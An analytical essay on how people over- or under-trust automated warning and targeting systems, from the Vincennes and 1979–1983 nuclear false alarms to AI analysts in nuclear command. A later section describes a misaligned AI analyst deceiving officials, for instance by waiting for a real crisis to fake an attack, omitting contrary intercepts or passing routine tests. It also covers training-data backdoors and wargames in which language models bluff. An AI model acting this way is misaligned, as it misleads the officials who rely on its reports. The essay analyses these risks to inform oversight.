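The Army had two shootdowns with Patriot in one month, and Kahn and colleagues describe one comparable Navy disaster, the Vincennes. These counts can't show that either policy is safer, because the circumstances differed. Patriot crews faced missiles arriving within a minute or so, while the Vincennes crew had about seven minutes and civilian air routes overhead. The events were also 15 years apart.

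The evidence about training also has a gap. Kahn and colleagues illustrate the Navy's scepticism about its equipment with a 1991 manual, which dates from three years after the Vincennes fired and so can't show what the ship's crew had learned. Under the same manual, crews must assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and it does not return the correct code, so a crew could doubt the equipment as advised and still shoot down an airliner.

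Accidents are also a biased sample, because there is usually no inquiry when an operator correctly overrules a wrong alert. The false missile warnings of 1979 to 1983 are partial exceptions. Nobody can calculate whether crews relied on Patriot too much overall without knowing how often they correctly overruled it, correctly followed it, or ignored it with harmful results. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 war. These suggest that the two shootdowns were not the only misclassifications, but they can't be used to work out how often misclassifications happened.

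Inquiries also have weaknesses. The investigators knew how each event had ended, which makes the right choice look clearer than it did at the time, and the armed forces were largely judging their own people. Fogarty could recover what many operators did at their consoles, but he had to rely on testimony for what Rogers and his air-defence adviser did.

The accidents show that trained crews can overlook correct data on their own screens, and that a safeguard such as keeping launchers on standby can create a new way to fire by mistake. To measure how often such failures happen, an air force would have to randomly assign comparable crews to different default modes in a simulator, with the same aircraft and the same errors.

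### The dispute over Lavender

Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza raises the same question about orders, but on a much larger scale. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, who described Lavender as a system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. After a sample check suggested that about 90% of Lavender's identifications were right, the army reportedly let staff adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

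The Israeli military disputed this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. In both accounts a person reviewed the output, but the accounts differ on what the review involved.

According to the officers, much of the deference came from policy. If the army asked reviewers only to confirm that a target was male, they could do so conscientiously and still approve every male civilian whom Lavender had wrongly marked. In *Black Box Warfare*, Israeli personnel who could refuse a replica system's recommendations were averse to following them. That result is consistent with the officers' account, because people may accept recommendations under orders that they would otherwise reject.

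Commanders also chose how many people became targets. The officers told +972 that the total depended on the score the army set as its threshold, and that lowering the threshold added people with weaker links to Hamas. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, far more than the army had usually allowed before. Even perfect checking of every identification would not have changed that limit.

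The score threshold can affect how many civilians are wrongly marked as targets more than human review does. In an invented example, a strict threshold marks 10,000 people, 5% of them civilians, and a looser one marks 30,000, 15% of them civilians. If reviewers catch a fifth of the errors in each case, 400 civilians remain marked under the strict threshold and 3,600 under the looser one.

| Threshold | Civilians wrongly marked | Left after review |
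|---|---|---|
| Strict | 500 | 400 |
| Loose | 4,500 | 3,600 |
| Loose, with reviewers twice as good at catching errors | 4,500 | 2,700 |

Making the reviewers twice as vigilant would remove 900 errors. Returning to the strict threshold would remove 3,200, but would also miss more real militants. A commander could therefore blame automation bias among junior staff for deaths that resulted mainly from the threshold she had chosen.

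### Maven in the war against Iran

US Central Command reportedly used the Maven Smart System in the 2026 war. The system combines satellite images, drone video and other data to help staff find and select targets. Its use alone doesn't show how much staff deferred to it or whether they had time to disagree.

Time is a reasonable concern, because saving labour is one of Maven's main attractions. In 2024 Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote the Patriot and Aegis comparison with Kahn, reported that about 20 people in an Army corps using Maven had matched the output of a targeting cell that employed about 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people approve as many targets as 2,000 did, each has a hundredth of the time per target. That may be harmless if the software has taken over only searching and copying, but it is more dangerous if analysts had used the lost time to argue about whether a building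 was what it seemed.

An official finding that a person had approved every target in Iran would not show how well human review worked. A person approved the shot at the Tornado, and another gave the order that launched the missile at the F/A-18. To judge the review, investigators would need to know what the reviewers saw besides Maven's output, how long they had for each target, and how often they rejected one. They would also need to know what instructions the reviewers had, who set the thresholds, and what happened to any officer who slowed the process by rejecting targets.

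## False missile warnings from 1979 to 1983

In 1979, 1980 and 1983, American and Soviet computers reported missile attacks that were not happening, and each time the officers on duty judged the reports false. These incidents left some of the best records of people rightly disbelieving a machine. The inquiries into the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, by contrast, studied crews who had fired on the wrong aircraft.

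The American alarms came from NORAD, the US-Canadian command in Colorado that watches for missile attacks. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the warning system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and radars then tracked the missile. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and a backup centre in Maryland. These three command posts also received some satellite and radar data directly, so their duty officers could compare it with NORAD's version.

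If anything looked like a threat, the duty officers held a missile display conference. The next stage, a threat assessment conference, brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only the last stage, a missile attack conference, included the president, and nobody had ever called one. A land-based Soviet missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine could take much less.

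### November 1979: a simulated attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's operational screens. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's report on the incident to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the total number of missiles on the screens at 1,400.

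NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false, and the Pentagon command centre called a threat assessment conference. But within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed inconsistencies. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. According to Brown, the conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight.

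Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off during the alarm, but the president was not aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews also went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown, however, told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown had better access to the records, but he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

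Neither Carter nor Brown heard about the alarm while it was happening. When Senator Hart asked why, NORAD officers said they had judged almost from the start that it was very probably false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

Brown reported that new rules for connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Four months later, test data entered the system as real data twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how a radar site's computer treated a simulated missile as real on 5 March, and how an operator in Australia set a switch to the wrong position on 6 March. Staff recognised both errors quickly, helped by knowing that tests were under way and a general was monitoring them. That month, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that investigators could not reproduce the November failure. He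 left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

### June 1980: random numbers from a faulty chip

The 1980 alarms began in a small computer that turned NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to check that the lines worked, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. A 46-cent chip apparently began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed an attack.

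Brown's memo to Carter, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), and the NORAD talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* record what the other command posts saw.

| Date | SAC | Pentagon | Backup centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles, for six seconds | None | 9,000 missiles |
| 3 June | 2, then 200 submarine-launched missiles; later 2,020 land-based ones | 200 submarine-launched missiles, 12 minutes after SAC's first warning | None |
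| 6 June | 2,000 land-based missiles | 6 missiles | 2,020 missiles |

On 3 June, SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft in less than two minutes and told them to start the engines. After the Pentagon's display began to show missiles too, its duty officer called a missile display conference. Soon there was also an indication that 220 land-based missiles had already landed. The duty officer raised the call to a threat assessment conference. NORAD confirmed that there was no attack, and the conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

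Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing very different things. The lack of detections was easy to see because each board displayed the sensor readings beside the computer's output.

Three days later, NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault by running its computers in the same configuration. SAC's crews started their engines again, even though NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of an attack, so he may have done so without believing the warning. Like the Patriot crews' default settings, the instruction had fixed part of the response in advance. SAC later told duty officers that, under most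 conditions, they should first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data.

The chip does not fully explain what happened. Neither 9,000 nor 6 contains a 2, and Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests.

#### The call to Brzezinski

Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member and CIA director, recounted Brzezinski's memory of one of these alarms in his 1996 memoir. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski thought the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation and was convinced the United States had to hit back. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

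The National Security Archive's 2012 history dates this call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Gates blames an exercise tape, which fits November. But the time and missile count fit June, when the alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington and SAC's displays showed 200 and then 2,020 missiles, a total close to Odom's second figure. Gates or Brzezinski may have merged the two alarms.

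If the account is roughly right, Brzezinski heard the reported number of missiles before he heard that the sensors had detected none. The duty officers had known this almost from the beginning, but their doubts nearly reached the president too late. A caveat in an intelligence assessment can similarly be lost before the assessment reaches a minister.

### September 1983: Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the system's command centre outside Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of missile engines.

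These basic facts are fairly well established, since Petrov's former commander also spoke publicly about the alarm in the 1990s. Petrov's reasoning is less certain because the evidence for it comes mainly from interviews he gave years later. He said that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also spoke of a gut feeling and said he had been far from certain.

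He may have misremembered some of what he learned later as a reason for his decision. Soviet ground radars could not detect an American missile until it rose above their horizon, several minutes after a satellite should have detected its launch, so he could have inferred little at first from the lack of radar detections. If he decided within a few minutes, as he recalled, their absence probably reassured him afterwards more than it influenced his decision. The airline pilots "remembered" cues that had never appeared in the simulator, which is a reason to be careful with any such account, even an honest one.

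Petrov's part in the outcome is also easy to exaggerate. He judged warnings and reported them, but had no authority to order a retaliatory strike. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to believe him, and the radars might have shown in time that the warning was false. He certainly spared them a very dangerous few minutes, but no one can know whether he prevented a war.

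### Four reasons for disbelief

| Reason | November 1979 | June 1980 | September 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other sensors saw nothing | Yes, noticed within a minute | Yes, from the start | In Petrov's later account, though probably of little use at first |
| Implausible attack pattern | Not at first sight | Yes | In Petrov's later account |
| Known faults in the system | Not mentioned in Brown's report | Yes, by 6 June | In Petrov's later account |
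| Political climate | Not mentioned in Brown's report | Not among the reasons officers gave | Made an attack seem more likely |

Independent sensors are the best-documented reason, and they mattered in a less famous alarm on 3 October 1979. One of three radars on the American west coast indicated with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile that would land off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, says that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have brought Brzezinski and Brown into the call. He did not because no second radar had confirmed the missile and its predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

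Nonsensical machine errors are easier to catch than believable ones. In June 1980, officers could use the attack pattern to recognise the false alarm because the errors were random. The pattern was much less help in November 1979, since the false data came from a scenario designed to resemble a Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says that the screens showed the signatures of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles.

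Petrov's argument from the number of missiles also depends on an assumption about the adversary's intentions. Hart and Goldwater warn that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the American radars and command posts early in an attack. An enemy might therefore open with a small salvo to blind its opponent. Petrov was right that the five reported missiles were a false alarm, but his assumption that "nobody starts a war like this" could have been wrong.

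American officers were also used to false alarms, which gave them another reason to doubt a warning. In the 18 months to the end of June 1980, they held 147 missile display conferences about possible threats to North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. Satellites could detect natural heat sources that resembled missile launches, so officers had to separate false signs from real ones every day. The reliability paradox describes the opposite situation, in which operators become less vigilant because a machine almost never fails.

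An alarm deserves more belief when an attack was already likely, but Hart and Goldwater's interviews do not include the political climate among the officers' reasons for dismissing the warnings. US-Soviet relations were worse in June 1980 than in November 1979 because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan in between, yet officers still dismissed the June warnings. In 1983, the climate should have made Petrov more inclined to believe his screen. According to the National Security Archive (2018), the head of the KGB had declared in 1981 that the KGB's main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, and senior Soviet figures feared a Western first strike in 1983.

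### Did the procedures work as designed?

Brown credited the whole warning system with catching the error in the November alarm, whereas people often draw the lesson that human judgment will catch a machine's mistakes. In his account, separate warning paths gave officers the data they needed to recognise the error, and the conferences let them compare notes before anyone took an irreversible step. Hart and Goldwater similarly argue that in June 1980 the "total system worked properly", because its human part corrected its electronic part.

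The American officers didn't need unusual courage or insight, because they had a second set of readings to check. The crew of the Vincennes also had correct data on their consoles, but they had no comparable routine for checking the reported descent against it before firing. This suggests that a military that wants its people to catch errors should focus more on giving ordinary duty officers an independent sensor than on finding officers like Petrov.

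But the procedures did not always help. On 3 October the duty officer avoided a needless escalation by departing from them. On 3 June, officers who were already convinced the data were false escalated to a threat assessment conference anyway. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did this to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference also triggered the takeoff of the Pacific Command's airborne command post, a standard precaution, after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

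Those who judged that the system had worked were partly judging their own performance. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission because the Joint Chiefs and SAC could not be left to review the problems alone. Brown told Carter that the June alarms had further weakened his own trust in the computers, though he still relied on the "human safeguards".

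The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes for organisational failures, according to the National Security Archive's 2012 history. The repeated entry of test data in March 1980 supports his argument. So does the fact that NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer and its superiors had refused for lack of money.

### Learning only from alarms that ended well

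Few people would have been left to study a false alarm that started a nuclear war, so the available cases are bound to be ones that ended well. There are also too few of them to show that the next one will. If each of the three famous alarms had carried a one-in-five chance of disaster, all three would still have ended safely about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). The 147 conferences about possible threats suggest that the ordinary risk was far lower, but few of those threats looked like a mass attack.

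The cases also show only that officers avoided an error of commission, not whether they would have recognised a real attack. None came, so an officer who dismissed every warning without looking at the sensors would have had a perfect record.

The timing was also lucky. Sagan argues that a false warning could have been more dangerous if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one looked threatening enough to prompt a threat assessment conference. If the chip had failed that day instead of 11 weeks later, the satellites would have detected real launches, and duty officers would have lost their best reason to doubt the warning.

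The precautions were themselves risky, because Soviet officers might have noticed American bombers starting their engines and raised their own alert. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, an American defence official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained to Carter about the November alarm. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign.

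False warnings continued after the repairs, according to *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, 1985 testimony by GAO, Congress's audit office. Each one gave officers more practice at disbelieving warnings, and Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead them to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a genuine attack if stray data had come first. An enemy able to put false data on the screens could have exploited the officers' well-founded scepticism.

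## An AI analyst in a nuclear crisis

The computers behind the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 reported a number of incoming missiles. An AI analyst could combine satellite, radar and other readings into one warning, and could also estimate what an adversary's leaders intend and rank the president's possible responses, from a phone call to a nuclear strike. Officers can check a reported launch against another sensor, but they can't check an estimate of intentions that way. A ranking of responses also depends on what the president values.

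Some of this work has begun. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to judge whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radars and other sources and find connections that analysts might miss. To help assess intentions, the CIA has experimented with a chatbot that simulates conversations with world leaders.

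### What governments have said about AI in nuclear command

American policy keeps AI out of the nuclear launch decision, but AI is entering the sensing, warning and decision-support layers of nuclear command, which supply the information behind that decision. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner make this point in their foreword to the survey of practitioners by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues.

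According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, Congress's defence authorization act for 2025 says that using AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording covers what happens after the president has decided, so it does not limit how far an AI may shape the decision.

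In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). *Dawn* reported that China's official summary of the meeting echoed the point.

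Donald Trump and Xi discussed human control of AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but accounts of what they agreed differ. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Its source was an interview with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, but Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as referring to decisions that AI "makes". An AI analyst makes no decisions, so Bessent's version might not cover it. China's state news agency reported only that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

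*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Xinhua's text of the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, from the Russian news site Pravda.Ru, reports that in December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for exclusively human control of nuclear command systems, and that no nuclear-armed state supported the call.

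Detailed rules have been slower to appear. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said in 2025 that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to bring AI into nuclear command (quoted in Hirsh, 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*). A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* still found safeguards missing and urged every nuclear-armed state to review its systems. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that states must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

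### How much weight a warning deserves

A president could keep all these promises, which determine who gives the order, and still trust an AI's report too much or too little. How much weight the report deserves depends on how often the system is wrong and how likely an attack was before the report arrived.

Suppose an AI analyst reports 95% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 2% of occasions when no attack is coming (both rates are invented). The table applies these rates to 100,000 occasions with a low prior (the probability assigned to an attack before seeing the AI's report) and 100,000 with a much higher one.

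| | Low tension | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of an attack | 0.1% | 5% |
| Real attacks | 100 | 5,000 |
| Real attacks the AI reports | 95 | 4,750 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | 1,900 |
| Probability of an attack after a report | 4.5% | 71% |

An attack is very unlikely in one case and likely in the other, even though the same system issued the same report. An official would be badly wrong to always believe the report when tension is low or always dismiss it in a crisis. Even a 4.5% chance of a nuclear attack is a good reason to wake the president, though retaliating on those odds would be a terrible decision.

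The general rule uses odds, which are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack:

odds after the report = odds before the report × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

Here the report multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.95 / 0.02, or 47.5. That is strong evidence, but an attack remains unlikely if the prior is tiny. Even a prior of 0.1% is much too high for an ordinary day, because a daily risk of that size would add up to a 31% chance of nuclear attack every year. If the prior on a quiet day were one in a million, the report would raise it to only about one in 21,000.

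The absence of a report is also evidence. In the severe crisis, it should lower the probability of an attack from 5% to about 0.3%. A president might reasonably keep her bombers on the ground because of it, so an AI that failed to report a real attack could also do great harm.

The AI analyst may also influence the prior. Suppose an official thinks an attack has a 5% chance before the warning because she has read a week of the same system's briefings about the adversary's growing hostility. If those briefings exaggerated and the right prior was 0.1%, then even if she weighs the warning correctly, she will put the chance at 71% afterward when it should be 4.5%.

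#### What a second opinion adds

A second warning of the same quality, from a source whose errors are independent of the first source's errors, would multiply the odds of an attack by 47.5 again. When tension is low, that raises the probability from 4.5% to about 69%. A radar that feeds a separate computer might provide such a warning. But if an AI has already combined the radar and satellite data into one assessment, nobody has a second source to consult.

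A person who has read the AI's report adds much less evidence. Suppose a duty analyst usually defers to the AI, so she endorses 98% of its correct warnings and 90% of its false ones. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that a warning is correct by 98/90, or about 1.09, which raises the probability from 4.5% to only 4.9%.

Her dissent is more informative than her agreement. She rejects 2% of the correct warnings and 10% of the false ones, so a rejection divides the odds that the warning is correct by five and lowers the probability to 0.9%. A president should therefore give more weight to an adviser's objection than to her agreement if she usually agrees with the machine. If several advisers have read the same report, their agreement may add almost no further evidence.

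### Accidental and deliberate errors

These calculations assume that the AI's mistakes are accidental. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might also report an attack because doing so served those goals. If it would report an attack whether or not one was coming, both rates are 100%, their ratio is 1, and the report should not change the official's estimate of the probability of an attack.

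She would rarely know she was dealing with such a system, but even a small suspicion matters. The next table starts from the 5% prior and assumes that the AI either has the error rates above or would report an attack regardless.

| Chance that the AI would report an attack regardless | Probability of an attack after its report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 71% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 5% | 42% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 100% | 5% |

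A one-in-twenty chance of deception lowers the figure from 71% to 42%. An independent radar warning of the same quality would raise it to about 97%. A second copy of the same AI might add nothing, because it could have the same goals and give the same false report.

Years of good performance can rule out frequent accidents but not this kind of deception. If an AI gives no false alarm on 1,000 independent occasions without an attack, its accidental false-alarm rate is probably below 0.3%. But an AI that was waiting for a real crisis to deceive its users would produce the same record as an honest one. More tests in ordinary conditions wouldn't distinguish the two, but simulated crises might if the AI couldn't tell they were simulated.

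Deliberate errors would also be harder to recognise. In June 1980, officers noticed when a faulty chip put nonsensical numbers of missiles on American screens. A deceptive system could wait until another sensor was out of service and then report a plausible attack. It could mislead without stating anything false, for example by leaving out intercepts that suggested the adversary was standing down. It could also hide a real attack.

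An enemy could cause the same problem even if the AI had no goals of its own. The Federation of American Scientists warns that attackers could plant a backdoor in a nuclear warning tool by poisoning its training data or tampering with its code, or could hijack a tool already in use with malicious inputs. An enemy with a backdoor would have good reason to save it for a war.

### Wargames in which language models play leaders

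In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. He ran 21 games between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

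Both sides made nuclear signals, a category that includes alerts and posturing, in 95% of the games. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games, from 64% for GPT-5.2 to 86% for Claude. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice turned a lesser attack by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

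The models' predictions resemble an AI analyst's work more than their choices of weapons do. On an escalation scale that runs up to 1,000, Claude's forecasts in games without a deadline were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Some of the worst mistakes came in games with a deadline. On the last turn of one, Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation, citing GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear attack.

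Payne argues that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint. But on the final turn it announced the same level of attack that it chose, which weakens the evidence for a planned deception. It may have changed course because it was about to lose. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. These are small samples, and the deadlines came with different scenarios, so something other than time pressure may explain part of the change. Still, an agency that had tested the model only without a deadline would not have known what it might do with one.

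Claude's record also shows that a model can be dependable when little is at stake and much less so when the stakes rise, so good behaviour in routine work may not continue in a crisis. At low stakes, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at high levels of escalation, 60% of its actions were more aggressive than announced. Bluffing a rival was part of the game, so these results don't show that Claude would deceive the people it was advising.

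Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, had earlier tested five older models. According to Hirsh, she gave them fictional crises resembling Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's threat to Taiwan. This seems to be the study she published in 2024 with Rivera and others, which found that models acting alone tended to escalate and could enter arms races.

*Human vs. Machine*, which Schneider wrote with Lamparth and others, compared how national security experts and language models played the same game. An early version of the paper covered 107 experts, and the later one covers 214, in 48 teams. The teams advised a fictional US president on a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams in separate games. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often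 as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

The study's results were mixed, although Payne summarises it as finding that models were significantly more aggressive than people. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use a new AI weapon, though only for automated targeting. The models sometimes responded strangely to instructions. For example, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the president's priorities included protecting American lives and avoiding a crisis with China. An AI analyst that ranked options this way could recommend an action its president was trying to avoid.

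The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the team's choices. This matters because an AI analyst would have to tell a cautious foreign leader from a reckless one. The models in Payne's games gave quite different descriptions of different opponents, so this weakness may have faded. However, describing an opponent's character is easier than predicting what the opponent will do.

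### How people weigh AI in a crisis

These games test how models behave when they play a leader, but they don't measure how much a real leader would believe a model. The harm a model does depends partly on that belief. Officials may avoid most of the harm from a belligerent model by ignoring its advice, but even a cautious model may do a great deal of harm if they accept its one false warning.

One part of *Human vs. Machine* tests how people respond to an AI's reliability by telling some teams of experts that the AI weapon was very accurate and others that it was not. This had no significant effect on the rules the teams recommended for using the weapon. Calibrated users would normally care about accuracy, as the West Point cadets did when they learned whether an adviser had been tested. But other concerns, such as fear of starting a war, may have mattered more to the experts than accuracy.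 The experiment also had only about 24 teams at each level of accuracy, so it could have missed a difference of 30 percentage points in how often teams chose a given action.

AI advice may also slow officials down. In a Taiwan crisis wargame that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, people playing leaders delayed their decisions while they examined the reasoning behind an AI's recommendations. A careful official should do this when she has a day, but if missiles will land in ten minutes, it could use up the time she needs to check a radar or call the adversary.

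The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing AI systems together with their operators, in conditions as close as possible to real use, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such tests could measure how far an officer's estimate moves when the AI is wrong, which the wargames between models do not measure.

### Whether AI would improve or distort crisis judgment

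The strongest evidence for using AI in warning systems would be a large fall in false alarms. In the low-tension example, cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise the probability that a reported attack is real from 4.5% to 32%. Raising the detection rate for real attacks from 95% to 99% would increase that probability only to 4.7%.

Agahi describes ways AI could reduce false alarms. It could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of known missiles, or recognise from odd readings that a sensor was faulty. It could also process data faster than people can, which might give leaders more time to think. But a filter that discarded faint signals could miss more real attacks, so the absence of a warning would be less reassuring. Officers who rarely saw a false alarm would also have less practice at spotting one.

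An AI could also help leaders judge an adversary's intentions. Holmes and Wheeler argue that its detached analysis could help them understand the adversary's point of view and find ways to show restraint. For example, a frightened president might benefit from a reminder that the other side's troop movements could be a response to her own.

Other scholars fear that generative AI would make crises worse. A model can write as many detailed scenarios as anyone requests, so their number is no evidence of how likely they are. But a leader who has read fifty accounts of how a naval incident leads to a nuclear strike may still come to see that outcome as likely. Historians and strategists have also written more about wars and escalation than about crises that passed quietly, so models trained on their work may predict escalation too often.

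These critics also worry that an AI would confidently report an ambiguous act as hostile. When Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar in 2025, it planned the strike to avoid casualties. People who knew the context could see an attempt to end the exchange, but a system that counted missiles might have reported aggression. If both sides raised their alert levels because of such reports, each would give the other's AI new evidence of hostile intent.

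Deferring to an AI analyst is dangerous, but it doesn't always make war more likely. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, and several models predicted restraint just before a nuclear attack. Language models also tend to agree with their users, so the same system might reassure a leader who hoped for peace and alarm one who feared an attack.

Verification is the problem in both arguments. Agahi's example is the strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, during the 2026 war against Iran. The American military was using AI in that war to analyse intelligence and identify targets. The strike alone doesn't establish that AI caused the error, but it shows how little time may pass between an unchecked assessment and an irreversible act, and there might be even less in a nuclear crisis.

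### Advice that can argue

In Logg and colleagues' experiment, national security professionals heavily discounted forecasts presented without supporting arguments, but a language model can also argue for its estimate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money.

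Deciding to give money is very different from believing that an attack is imminent, and officials may be harder to persuade than most people. But the result makes it risky to assume that, because officials are reluctant to accept numbers, they would also resist an AI's arguments.

Persuasiveness is also weak evidence of truth. A champion debater can argue convincingly for whichever side she is assigned, so a convincing speech from her is little evidence that her side is right. If an AI could argue equally well that an attack was coming and that it was not, an official should not change her estimate of the odds because its argument was good. She could test this by asking the AI to argue the opposite case. If both arguments convinced her, she would have learned only that the AI is persuasive.

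An argument deserves more weight when she can check the evidence for it. She can look at a photograph to check a claim that fuel trucks reached a missile base at dawn, but she has no similar way to check the bare assertion that "the adversary has decided to strike." Even if every fact is true, a deceptive AI could have chosen only those that support its conclusion.

### How a nuclear crisis differs from the experiments

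The participants who identified aircraft could look at the wings and tail, but an official can't directly observe a foreign leader's intentions. The leader may still be undecided, and his choice may depend on what the official's own government does next. An estimate of his intentions is therefore partly a forecast of how he will react to decisions the official has not yet made.

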